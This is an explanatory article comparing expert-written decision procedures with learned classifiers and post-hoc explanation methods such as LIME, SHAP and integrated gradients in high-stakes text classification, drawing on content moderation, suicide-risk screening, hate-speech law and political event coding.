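# Expert-written decision procedures and post-hoc explanations in high-stakes text classification

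## What are the two ways of classifying a text and justifying the result?

Text classification is the task of assigning texts to predefined categories, such as sorting email into inbox or spam, or news stories into politics or sport. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani's 2002 survey of the field, formally defines a classifier as a function that returns true or false for every pair of a document and a category. The classifier should agree as often as possible with a target function, which describes how the documents ought to be classified. Nobody knows the target function, so expert labels are used in its place, and experts disagree. Sebastiani gives the example of an article about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie, which an indexer could reasonably file under politics, jazz, both or neither.

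Most mistakes of this kind do little harm. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reserves the term "high stakes" for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, with medicine and criminal justice as her main examples. Removing posts from online platforms can also be a high-stakes decision. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, checks posts against written rules, and by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta reports in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. Even 0.1% of a hundred billion would be a hundred million pieces. The figure also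 doesn't measure what share of the removals were wrong, since most of the content was never a candidate for removal.

A clinic that sorts patients' written messages faces the same task with a different risk. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *ACT* with two descriptions of symptoms. Both patients report nasal congestion, muscle pain, chills and loss of appetite, but only one is coughing blood, and a system that screens for tuberculosis has to pick out that detail.

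In conflict research, a wrong label does less direct harm than one that closes someone's account or delays their treatment. Political scientists turn news reports into databases of who did what to whom and use them to monitor and forecast conflict, so many wrong labels may produce a forecast that misleads the people who rely on it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) shows how fine the distinctions between labels can be. If an Algerian activist announces a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces, the event is classified as a threat. Staging the strike is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is yielding, which counts as cooperation.

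Political scientists write such definitions and boundary rules in a codebook, and platforms write theirs in a policy. Anyone affected by a label can ask how it follows from these criteria.

### Learned classifiers and expert decision procedures

A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to label texts. Experts label a collection of texts by hand. Developers set part of the collection aside for testing and convert the rest into numbers. In the systems that Sebastiani surveyed, a word's weight was usually the number of times it occurred in the text, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of training texts divided by the number that contained the word. A word that occurs three times in a message, and in only 10 of 1,000 training texts, scores 3 × log(100), or 6 in base 10. A word found in every training text scores zero. A learning algorithm then searches for a combination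 of the weights that reproduces the experts' labels. The developers run the classifier on the texts they set aside and count how often its labels match the experts'. Neural networks have since replaced these hand-designed weights with representations learned during training, but the sequence of labelling, training and testing is the same.

An expert decision procedure is a tree, checklist or ordered list of rules, written by people who know the subject, that assigns a label to a text based on the answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, Sebastiani reproduces a rule that labels a news story as being about wheat if it contains "wheat" and any of "farm", "commodity" or "tonnes"; "bushels" and "export"; or "wheat" and "winter" but not "soft".

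More elaborate procedures work in stages. *A News Story Categorization System* (Hayes, Knecht and Cellio) describes a pilot from the software company Carnegie Group that proposed topics based on a story's vocabulary and then looked for evidence against them. Strong conflict words and phrases earned two points and weaker ones earned one. At four points the system proposed both "war" and "disorders". One story described a tennis player emerging from a "pitched battle" at Wimbledon. In its trace, the recorded sequence of questions and answers, the story's conflict vocabulary passed the threshold, the next check found the word "tennis", and the system withdrew both topics.

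In the tennis story, the trace is the reason for the result. A reader can repeat the steps, get the same result, and see which step to dispute. Such a system is transparent by design because the steps a person reads are the steps that produce the decision. A large learned classifier decides by arithmetic on far more numbers than a person can follow, so engineers apply a separate method afterward to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common type, feature attribution, scores each word for its contribution to the output. A post-hoc explanation may be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the decision, or it may only sound plausible.

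Official statements can leave the same doubt. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reported that a Meta vice president first attributed the suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day to security systems that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Either statement may be true, but an outsider who has only the statements cannot tell which one describes the trigger. Meta was acting against an account rather than classifying a text, but explanations of text classifications can raise the same difficulty.

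### From hand-written rules to language models

In the 1980s most working systems ran on hand-written rules. The best known was CONSTRUE, which Carnegie Group built for the news agency Reuters. Hayes and Weinstein (1990) reported in *CONSTRUE/TIS* that its first deployment, the Topic Identification System (TIS), had replaced human indexers on the online service Country Reports. They reported that TIS was about as accurate overall as the indexers, and cheaper, faster and more consistent. In a test on Reuters stories, CONSTRUE scored 0.90 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Sebastiani acknowledged that this was better than the best learned classifiers of the late 1990s, but nobody had tried another classifier on the same stories, and it was unclear whether they were a random or a favourable sample.

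Writing the rules was slow. The developers of the pilot read many stories, wrote patterns by intuition, ran them, and fixed the errors while trying not to cause new ones. Six topics took about six person-months. The human categorizers they were imitating used 72 topics, which would have taken six person-years at the same rate. Sebastiani calls this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck: a rule-writing specialist and a subject expert must both work on the rules again whenever the categories change, and the work must start over for a new subject.

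Reuters ran into the bottleneck itself. *The Reuters Corpus Volume 1*, which Rose, Stevenson and Whitehead wrote in 2002 while working at Reuters, explains why the company turned away from TIS. Only people with specialised knowledge could write its rules, so new codes were hard to add. The rules also gave no indication of confidence, so editors could not concentrate on the doubtful stories. Editors corrected about 77% of the stories that TIS had coded, against about 5% of those that a human colleague had coded. The contrast with the 1990 report is less stark than it looks, because any change to any code counted as a correction, the scheme had hundreds of codes for topics, industries and regions, and the editors could see which stories had come straight from the machine.

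With learned classifiers, experts label examples instead of writing rules. Sebastiani argued that labelling is the easier job, because people can pick out instances of a concept more easily than they can describe it in words. The same learning program can also be used for any set of categories. This approach became dominant in research during the 1990s. Its drawback was that classifiers no longer used the written definitions of the categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that developers never give a traditional safety classifier the policy itself, so it has to infer the policy from texts that people labelled under it.

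Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text, can apply the written criteria directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text and returns a label with its reasoning, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better. ACT, a system by Grari and colleagues, instead uses a tree of yes/no questions in ordinary language, and an LLM answers each one about the text. An algorithm finds those questions from labelled examples, so ACT is a readable learned classifier, not an expert decision procedure.

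### Readable, truthful and correct

Debates about these systems often confuse three properties, although a system can have any one of them without the others. A system has a readable structure if a person can follow its steps. Its reasons are truthful if they are the ones that produced the decision. Its decisions are correct if they match the labels that competent experts would give after careful thought.

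Carnegie Group's pilot system labeled a story about a "disposable diaper war" between Procter & Gamble and its competitors as disorders. It labeled a report on security for the Pope's visit to Colombia as metals, because of a background passage on emerald mines. Anyone could read the system's rules, and a trace would have accurately shown how it reached each label. Yet both labels were absurd, and Hayes and colleagues admit that human categorizers never make errors of this kind.

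A truthful explanation is easy to produce if it doesn't have to be readable, but it is then of little use. A complete printout of a neural network's calculations shows exactly what produced the output, whether that output is right or wrong, but no reader could follow it. An opaque classifier may also label a post correctly while the accompanying explanation highlights words that didn't affect the label.

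A decision can also come with readable criteria that did not determine it. He and colleagues gave language models a detailed codebook and then reversed the order of its entries. This changed 21.2% of the labels on a set of 312 texts, even though the definitions stayed the same and their order has no bearing on what counts as a protest or a threat. A researcher who justified one of those labels by quoting the definition would be giving an incomplete reason at best, and for some texts would be defending a wrong label. The models' labeling lacks rule adherence, which requires labels to follow the written criteria and to change when the criteria change in substance.

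### Measuring whether the decisions are correct

Hayes and colleagues tested their pilot on 500 new stories, measuring recall, the share of the human categorizers' topic assignments that the system also made, and precision, the share of the system's assignments that the humans had also made. Across the six topics, recall averaged 84% and precision 72%. A Carnegie Group employee who had not worked on the system then judged each disagreement without knowing which side had assigned the topic, and debatable cases counted in the system's favour. After this adjustment, recall and precision both averaged 93%. The increase came partly from inconsistency among the human categorizers, who missed 19% of the "disorders" assignments by the adjusted count, and partly from the generous scoring of debatable cases.

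The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all classes. Suppose that 10 of 100 posts are threats. A classifier that labels every post harmless is 90% accurate, but its F1 is 0.95 on harmless posts and 0 on threats, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. Another classifier finds eight of the ten threats and mislabels four harmless posts as threats. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 94%, but its macro-F1 is 0.85. Macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, which suits tasks where the rare class is the dangerous one. Scores are comparable only for the same set of categories. When He and colleagues gave four language models only the label names, mean macro-F1 was 0.893 for telling cooperation from conflict and 0.457 for choosing among 15 kinds of event in the same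 texts.

AUC applies to classifiers that give each text a score. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two urgent messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three routine ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the urgent message scores higher in five of the six possible urgent-routine pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC measures only how well the scores rank the messages and doesn't depend on a cut-off. If the clinic treats everything above 0.5 as urgent, it misses one of the two urgent messages and treats one routine message as urgent.

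Any of these scores also depends on where the test texts come from. If a classifier is trained on posts from a gaming forum, labeled by that forum's moderators, then a test on other posts from the same forum and moderators is in-domain, while a test on posts from a patient support group, labeled under that group's rules, is out-of-domain. The score may fall because people write differently in the support group, or because its rules differ from the forum's, in which case the classifier is marked wrong for applying the standard it was trained on. He and colleagues ran into the second problem with a test set of 802 examples from two other collections. The event types in those collections matched their own categories only approximately, so they scored only the distinction between cooperation and conflict.

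### Positions in the debate

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, because an explanation of an opaque model can be wrong about what the model computes. Proponents of post-hoc explanation would keep the opaque model for its accuracy on material such as free text, and explain its individual outputs. A third position is to rely on measured performance. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a version of this, in which the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system once it consistently does better than existing methods. Outsiders have little information for checking such tests. Wallace reported that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how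 they test them.

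## How does an expert-written procedure reach a decision?

An expert decision procedure consists of a set of questions q₁, …, qₙ and a structure g. Each question takes a text x and returns yes or no, and g turns the answers into a label: L(x) = g(q₁(x), …, qₙ(x)). Applying g again to the answers recorded in a trace gives the same label.

A procedure can go wrong because a question is answered incorrectly or because its rules assign the wrong label to correct answers. A reader can check the rules by hand before the procedure has classified any texts, but checking an answer requires going back to the text. If a neural network supplied the answer, the trace shows the answer but not how the network reached it, so only the steps from answers to label are transparent by design.

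### Trees, checklists and ordered rules

A procedure can combine the same answers in several ways, one of which is a tree. The short version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to screen patients, is a small tree with six questions. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) reproduces the form. The questions are whether the person has (1) wished to be dead, (2) thought of killing themselves, (3) thought about how, (4) had some intention of acting, (5) worked out a plan, and (6) done or prepared anything to end their life. The interviewer always asks questions 1 and 2, then asks questions 3 to 6 if the answer to question 2 is yes, or only question 6 if it is no. A trace from a tree contains only the questions along one path, so a person who answers no to question 2 has a trace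 of three entries, for questions 1, 2 and 6.

A checklist requires an answer to every question and counts the yeses. The label applies if the count reaches a threshold k. With n questions, k = 1 means any yes is enough, and k = n means every answer must be yes. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023) uses k = 1 with the nine symptoms of a standard depression questionnaire. This threshold is so low that a post mentioning only tiredness counts as depression. Checklists are compact when many combinations of answers lead to the same label. "Any five of nine symptoms" takes one line, while an equivalent tree would need 252 end points.

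A procedure with ordered rules works down a list and stops at the first rule whose conditions hold. Exceptions and severe cases go at the top. Roy and colleagues wrote the Columbia conditions as ordered rules. The label is "attempt" if all six conditions hold, "behavior" if the first five hold, "ideation" if the first two hold, and "indication" if only the first holds. The order matters because a text that meets all six conditions also meets the first five and the first two.

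Anyone who reads these four rules can find faults in them. If a post describes an aborted suicide attempt but contains nothing about wishing to be dead, only the sixth condition holds, so none of the rules applies. But under the scale's own guidelines, a yes to the fourth, fifth or sixth question means high risk, whatever the other answers (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*). Read literally, the rule for "behavior" also requires three things that exclude one another: thoughts of a method without intent, intent without a specific plan, and a specific plan with intent.

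A procedure also needs a rule for unanswered questions. An interviewer can ask again, but a post or transcript may not mention the matter. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, had this problem with records from Lebanon's national helpline, whose operators had not always recorded all of the Columbia items. The study's "high risk" label applies if any of three items is present, so one recorded yes is enough even if the other two are missing. If every recorded item is a no and at least one is missing, the label is undetermined. The researchers dropped these calls because counting a missing answer as a no could have trained their models to overlook people at risk.

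### Three ways to answer a question

The oldest method is to look for word patterns. Universal PETRARCH (UP), a program that codes political events, matches sentences against about 81,000 verb patterns, so a reader can see exactly which pattern produced an answer. *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues, 2023) reports that UP was right about 85.5% of the events it labelled as verbal conflict. But UP found only 51.9% of the verbal conflicts in the test set, because it misses any wording its dictionary lacks.

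Such a dictionary is hard to complete because people invent so many names for the same group. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, collected 1,000 German posts and found that the median social group went by 20 different expressions, and one group by 135. Some were sarcastic, such as "gold pieces" for people of colour. Patterns can also match harmless statements, such as Zufall and colleagues' example of someone who "threatens" to burn a candle.

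A second method uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The developer rewrites the question as a statement, called a hypothesis, and a model scores how strongly the text supports it. Hu and colleagues tried this on a report that Indonesian students said they would stage mass demonstrations to demand reforms from President Suharto's government. The hypothesis that the students had protested against the government scored 92.5 out of 100, although the word "protest" does not appear in the report, while the hypothesis that they had provided aid to the government scored 0.8.

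That score also shows that the NLI model barely distinguished a planned protest from a real one, since the students had only said that they would demonstrate. "Requested" scored 92.7, and the students were requesting something, but the codebook allows only one label. A more specific hypothesis, "threatened to protest against", scored 97.3. The quality of the answers therefore depends heavily on how the experts word the hypotheses and which ones the system compares.

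An LLM can answer the question in its ordinary wording. Roy and colleagues asked Text-Davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, about each Columbia condition separately and then applied their rules to the answers. They compared it with smaller models that turned the post and the condition into lists of numbers and answered yes if the two were similar enough. The LLM gave the best results on the suicide-risk posts. This is unsurprising, since similarity mostly reflects whether two texts share a topic, and a post can discuss suicide without affirming any of the conditions. Tone is harder to judge, and Roy and colleagues found from the explanations experts had rated unhelpful that the models had trouble telling casual remarks from serious ones, such as a user's comment about wanting to die of boredom in class. An LLM's answers may also depend on irrelevant features of the prompt, as the reversed codebook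 showed.

### Coding a hunger strike

Hu and colleagues built ZSP to address the two weaknesses of NLI that the student protest example exposed. The system uses PLOVER, a codebook that sorts 15 main event categories into four groups: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. ZSP receives a sentence in which someone has already marked the source (who acts) and the target (whom the action concerns). It then works through a three-level tree.

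1. **Context.** The NLI model scores 76 hypotheses in the past tense, about five per category, such as "[source] launched protests against [target]". The system keeps the leading candidates, for example up to three that score within 0.1 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. **Mode.** For each surviving candidate, the system checks whether the event has happened or is only planned, by scoring a future version such as "threatened to launch protests against". A planned protest becomes THREATEN, and planned aid becomes AGREE.
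3. **Class disambiguation.** Ordered rules settle the remaining overlaps. The main one, Conflict Override, gives material conflict priority over verbal conflict, so a protest that makes a demand is a PROTEST and not a REQUEST.

Other rules handle narrower exceptions. Withdrawing troops counts as YIELD, but withdrawing peacekeepers counts as SANCTION, so a hypothesis about peacekeepers overrides one about troops. The system also subtracts a small amount, such as two percentage points, from the score of every CONSULT hypothesis, because almost any dealing between two parties implies that they met or talked.

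The Algerian activist in the hunger-strike example from He and colleagues is Salaheddine Sidhoum. They shortened the version in which he carries out the strike from a real test example and constructed the other two. Worked by hand through the published hypotheses, the three versions give these traces:

| What the text reports | Context | Mode | Disambiguation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidhoum announces a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces | "Launched protests against" and "expressed complaints of" are the closest | "Threatened to launch protests against" fits better than the past version | Protest takes priority over complaint | THREATEN |
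| He stages the strike | "Launched protests against" and "expressed complaints of" both fit | "Threatened to launch protests against" fits worse than the past version | Protest takes priority over complaint | PROTEST |
| He ends the strike after negotiating with them | "Reduced protest against" and "undertook more negotiation with" both fit | "Promised to reduce protest" fits worse, since the strike is over | CONSULT loses two points | YIELD |

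The model's actual scores could differ from a reader's judgement. The third trace is the most fragile. YIELD and CONSULT are both forms of cooperation, so Conflict Override doesn't apply and the label depends on which hypothesis scores higher after the deduction. Hu and colleagues report a real case with an even smaller margin. In the sentence, one party "had approved an agreement" with another, which is SUPPORT. The matching hypothesis scored 96.9, but "agreed to sign an agreement", which belongs to AGREE, scored 97.0. A trace would record that decision accurately, but a 0.1-point difference is a poor reason to choose one label over another.

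Readers can also check the codebook rules for consistency. Hu and colleagues classify a statement that a country would stop its aid as REJECT, because it contradicts future aid. But their table of hypotheses lists cutting aid under SANCTION, and a threatened sanction is THREATEN. The same statement could therefore be labeled REJECT or THREATEN, depending on where the coder starts.

On the 1,033 test examples, ZSP reached a macro-F1 of 0.824 over the 15 categories, compared with 0.463 for UP. When He and colleagues gave LLMs the codebook directly, their best prompting condition averaged 0.633 over four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best of which scored 0.718. They did not test larger models, so these results don't show how ZSP compares with a current frontier model.

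The test set may have favoured ZSP, because 335 of its 1,033 examples came from the codebook and related materials, and ZSP's hypotheses also came from the codebook. The prompts that He and colleagues wrote had a similar advantage because they drew on the codebook too, but UP benefited less because its dictionary is general. On the test set from two other collections, ZSP still beat UP by 0.880 to 0.672 at telling cooperation from conflict.

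Hu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed. When the NLI model compared all 222 codebook descriptions at once, macro-F1 was 0.557. The first level of ZSP alone reached 0.782, the second raised this to 0.794, and the third to 0.824. Most of the improvement came from choosing a few well-worded statements and comparing statements of the same kind. Mode probably contributes more than the gain from the second level suggests, because some first-level hypotheses, such as "reduced protest against", already describe a reversed event.

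### A legal procedure

Zufall and colleagues built a decision tree from a 2008 European Union law that requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Under the tree, a post is punishable only if it refers to such a group, or to a person as a member of one, and incites hatred or violence. A call to shoot left-wingers incites violence but isn't punishable under this standard, because political groups are not on the list. Posts about "refugees" in general aren't punishable under it either, although German law protects refugees.

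The first test was whether the tree led people to the right legal answer. Prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre judged 156 posts from their own training and experience, without seeing the tree. Volunteers had invented the posts, because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real post that was punishable. The prosecutors largely agreed with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the German law agreed very little, while those who used the tree's questions were more consistent and closer to the prosecutors.

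Results on the full set of 1,000 posts were weaker. Two laypeople labelled all of them and a lawyer labelled 101. Zufall and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Between pairs of annotators, kappa was 0.52 to 0.70 on whether a post targeted a listed group and 0.52 to 0.69 on whether it incited anything, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether it was punishable. The separate questions help show where annotators disagreed, since kappa was 0.56 to 0.74 for inciting violence but only 0.00 to 0.39 for inciting hatred.

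The researchers then trained language models to answer the questions and used the tree to combine the answers. This gave an F1 score of 0.42 for punishable posts, against 0.39 for a model that predicted punishability directly. Only 40 posts were punishable, so such a small difference means little. The types of error differed more. The tree found more of the punishable posts than the direct model did (43% against 28%), but a smaller share of the posts it flagged were punishable (41% against 69%). The model again did poorly on inciting hatred, with an F1 of 0.11, compared with 0.72 for inciting violence. Only 14 posts incited hatred, so it had very few examples to learn from. Zufall and colleagues advise against using any such system for legal decisions without human supervision.

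### Clinical procedures

Bjureberg and colleagues tested the Columbia questions in their original form, as an interview. Staff at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department asked patients the questions on arrival, and the researchers followed 18,684 patients through the national register of deaths. Thirteen died by suicide within a week. A cut-off at the third question, about methods, had an estimated sensitivity of 56.5%, so it identified a little over half of those who died. It also flagged about a quarter of everyone else. At those rates, roughly one in 600 flagged patients would die by suicide within the week. These figures support the advice in Britain's NICE guidelines against using such scales to predict suicide.

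Applying the questions to written text is more modest than predicting what will happen to a person, because the label describes only what they have disclosed. The systems that attempt it differ in where they keep the rule. Roy and colleagues kept it in ordinary code, which worked out the label from the models' answers to each condition. They automatically labelled 448 Reddit posts, then three experts corrected 235 of the labels and recorded which conditions justified each correction. On those 235 posts, adding the conditions and rules raised performance by up to 14% over the same models trained to predict the label directly. The experts found the resulting explanations helpful 70% of the time, against 47% for highlighted words. However, they had been told that the explanations came from humans and the highlighted words from language models, which could account for some of the gap.

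Patil and colleagues put the rule into the prompt instead. They gave LLMs all six criteria at once and asked for a severity score from 0 to 6, with reasoning for each question. The best model matched the human label on 73.3% of 1,200 short Reddit posts, and most errors were between neighbouring levels. The output looks like a trace, but no separate step computes the score from the answers, so a model could give a score that doesn't follow from them.

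Ma and colleagues used the rule only to produce training labels. Helpline operators answered the Columbia questions during the call, the rule turned their answers into a label, and models learned to predict that label from the transcript. The best model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in a test set of 60, with a macro-F1 of 0.85. Although an expert procedure defined its categories, the model is a learned classifier that outputs a single word, with no record of how it reached that output.

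### Getting the rules from experts

Experts had already written down much of the knowledge behind these procedures. Hu and colleagues converted the PLOVER codebook into hypotheses in a few days, whereas labelling about 1,000 examples had typically taken them more than several months. They included only the most common rules for difficult cases, because a long list of exceptions would have made the system as inflexible as the dictionaries it was meant to replace.

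Written criteria also have gaps. The European decision doesn't define incitement to hatred in detail, so Zufall and colleagues turned to German court rulings. Under these rulings, a statement must be capable of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude towards the group, and its author must intend that effect. Intent is hard to judge from a short post, which may be one reason annotators agreed so little on this question.

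Another approach is to ask experts for their reasons while they judge real cases. In *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2022) stored the path through the Columbia questions with each label. For one user, who wrote that few days passed without thoughts of self-harm, the record shows a yes to the first question, a no to the second, and the label "ideation". Unlike labels alone, these records show which question two experts answered differently.

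Legal training doesn't remove disagreement. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with backgrounds in criminal law, criminology and European law to judge 100 hateful posts under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Each spent about ten hours, including three hours reading the laws. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.42 for Italian law, 0.43 for British law and only 0.19 for Greek law. The German prosecutors had agreed much more, but they worked with a single law that they applied in their jobs. Two of these three annotators had master's-level training, and the third was a doctoral student.

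One post in the set read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive in the words. The third considered when the post appeared and what the wall referred to, and judged it prosecutable. They disagreed about what counts as evidence, which the instructions had not specified. Whoever writes a procedure could settle this by stating whether the reader may consider events outside the text.

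Other disagreements are about the law itself, and a clearer instruction may not resolve them. Korre and colleagues recorded these on a four-point scale, on which a post is "prosecutable" if all three experts say so and "likely prosecutable" if two do. In their 2022 system, Roy and colleagues similarly gave each path through the tree a probability. If two of three annotators took the path to "behavior or attempt", that label received a probability of about two thirds for the post.

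## How are learned classifiers explained, and are the explanations true?

Experts who disagree about a label from a written procedure can look for the question they answered differently, but a learned classifier gives them no questions to compare. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examines language models fine-tuned to return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. In one example, a model read a note about a 58-year-old man with chest pressure spreading to his left arm, very low blood pressure and cold, clammy skin. It gave probabilities of 0.896 for immediate care, 0.061 for urgent care and 0.043 for non-urgent care, but no reasons. The answer is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on the blood pressure or on the note's closing remark that the family is very worried.

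### From words to a score

A classifier of this kind starts as a language model trained on general text. It splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. A series of layers then recalculates each list using the lists of other tokens, so the numbers for "threat" differ between "a threat" and "not a threat". The last step multiplies one token's list by a set of weights to produce a number, called a logit, for each label.

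The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. With two labels whose logits are a and b, the probability of the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If the logit is 1.4 for "threatening" and 0 for "harmless", the probability of "threatening" is about 0.80.

To fine-tune the model, developers run it on labelled texts and repeatedly adjust its weights to make the correct labels more probable. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and developers don't set any of them by writing a rule about, for example, threats or blood pressure.

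### Attributing the score to words

Leave-one-out, the simplest attribution method, deletes a word, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls. It works poorly when either of two words or phrases would be enough for the decision. In Delaunay's illustration, a triage note contains two alarming signs, and deleting one lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The model's underlying evidence weakens much more, from 4.5 to 2.8 in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

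LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, deletes many random combinations of words instead. Let zᵢ be 1 if word i stays in the text and 0 if it goes, and let v(z) be the classifier's score for what remains. LIME looks for the word scores φ₁, …, φₘ that minimise

Σ π(z) [v(z) − (φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ)]² + α(φ₁² + … + φₘ²)

The sum runs over the altered texts. The weight π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original, and the α term discourages extreme scores. For texts close to the original, LIME therefore replaces the classifier with a weighted sum of the original's words.

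SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The words are the players and the score is the payoff. If N is the set of words in the text and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. It equals the average change in the score when word i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. The values for all the words add up to the full text's score minus the baseline score, a property that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) calls local accuracy.

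A text of 30 words has more than a billion such subsets, so most software uses an approximation. KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but weights the samples using a formula from game theory. Delaunay used up to 512 altered texts per explanation. Each explanation took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds with the fast models he tested, and would take 4 to 41 minutes with a model that writes out its answers.

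Integrated gradients, also from 2017, uses the classifier's internal calculations. It starts from a baseline b, such as a blank input, and moves in a straight line to the numbers x that represent the actual text. The attribution of the j-th number is

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xⱼ] dt

The derivative is the rate at which the score f changes with that number, and the integral averages this rate along the line. A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers that represent it. The calculation requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders seldom have. Also, most points on the line don't correspond to actual words.

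### "Not" and "threat"

Suppose classifier A scores how threatening a post is, and only two of the post's words affect the score. Classifier B responds to the same words differently.

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "threat" only | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "not" only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The post contains both words. In classifier A, adding "threat" first raises the score by 0.7 (from 0.1 to 0.8), and adding it after "not" raises the score by 0.1 (from 0.1 to 0.2), so its Shapley value is the average, +0.4. Adding "not" first changes nothing, and adding it after "threat" lowers the score by 0.6 (from 0.8 to 0.2), so its value is −0.3. The two values sum to +0.1, the difference between the score for the full post (0.2) and the score with neither word (0.1).

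These numbers are correct averages, but they are easy to misread as the effect of deleting each word. Deleting "threat" from the post would lower the score by 0.1, not 0.4, and deleting "not" would raise it by 0.6, not 0.3.

The attributions also don't show the rule that classifier A follows, which is roughly that "threat" raises the score unless "not" is present. Classifier B has the same attributions, +0.4 and −0.3, yet deleting "threat" from the post would raise its score from 0.2 to 0.3. A moderator who took +0.4 to mean that the word had made this post look more threatening would be right about A and wrong about B. The hand-written rule for wheat stories avoided this ambiguity by including its exception explicitly: "wheat" and "winter", but not "soft".

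Switching to integrated gradients or LIME doesn't help, because both can give the same two numbers. Integrated gradients does so for the simplest smooth version of classifier A, f = 0.1 + 0.7t − 0.6tn, where t and n run from 0 to 1 as "threat" and "not" are added. LIME does so if all four texts have equal weight and there is no penalty on large word scores. Its weighted sum then misses each of the classifier's four scores by 0.15, and gives a post that contains only "not" an impossible probability of −0.05. Weighting the texts differently would change the errors but not eliminate them, because no weighted sum can reproduce a rule with an "unless".

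Delaunay gives a starker example, in which a text contains two code words. Each word gets half the credit whether the model flags texts with either word or only texts with both, so the attributions don't show whether one word would have been enough.

One remedy is to score pairs of words as well. The interaction between two words is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is −0.6 for classifier A and −1.0 for B. Delaunay used such interactions to identify rules he had planted in models' instructions. He correctly identified every two-word "and" rule, 82.1% of the two-word "or" rules and 57.1% of the three-word "or" rules. Calculating the interactions in log-odds raised the figures for "or" rules to 100% and 89.3% respectively. But a 30-word post has 435 pairs, and exceptions can involve three or more words, so the explanation soon becomes as hard to read as the classifier itself.

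### Stand-in models

Engineers can also imitate the whole classifier with a stand-in model, which is a short rule or scorecard fitted to the classifier's outputs. The stand-in's fidelity is the share of the classifier's decisions that it reproduces.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built stand-ins for fine-tuned language models with 800 million weights. Their method translates the model's internal states at several layers into the vocabulary words they most resemble, then keeps the words whose frequencies differ most between the two labels. It treats each of these words as a yes-or-no variable and fits a scorecard that adds a positive or negative weight for each one present. They then froze the scorecard and measured its fidelity on new texts.

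Across six tasks with two labels each, rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted scorecards to 16 words that appear in the texts.

| Task | Always choosing the commonest label | 16 literal words | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
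| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
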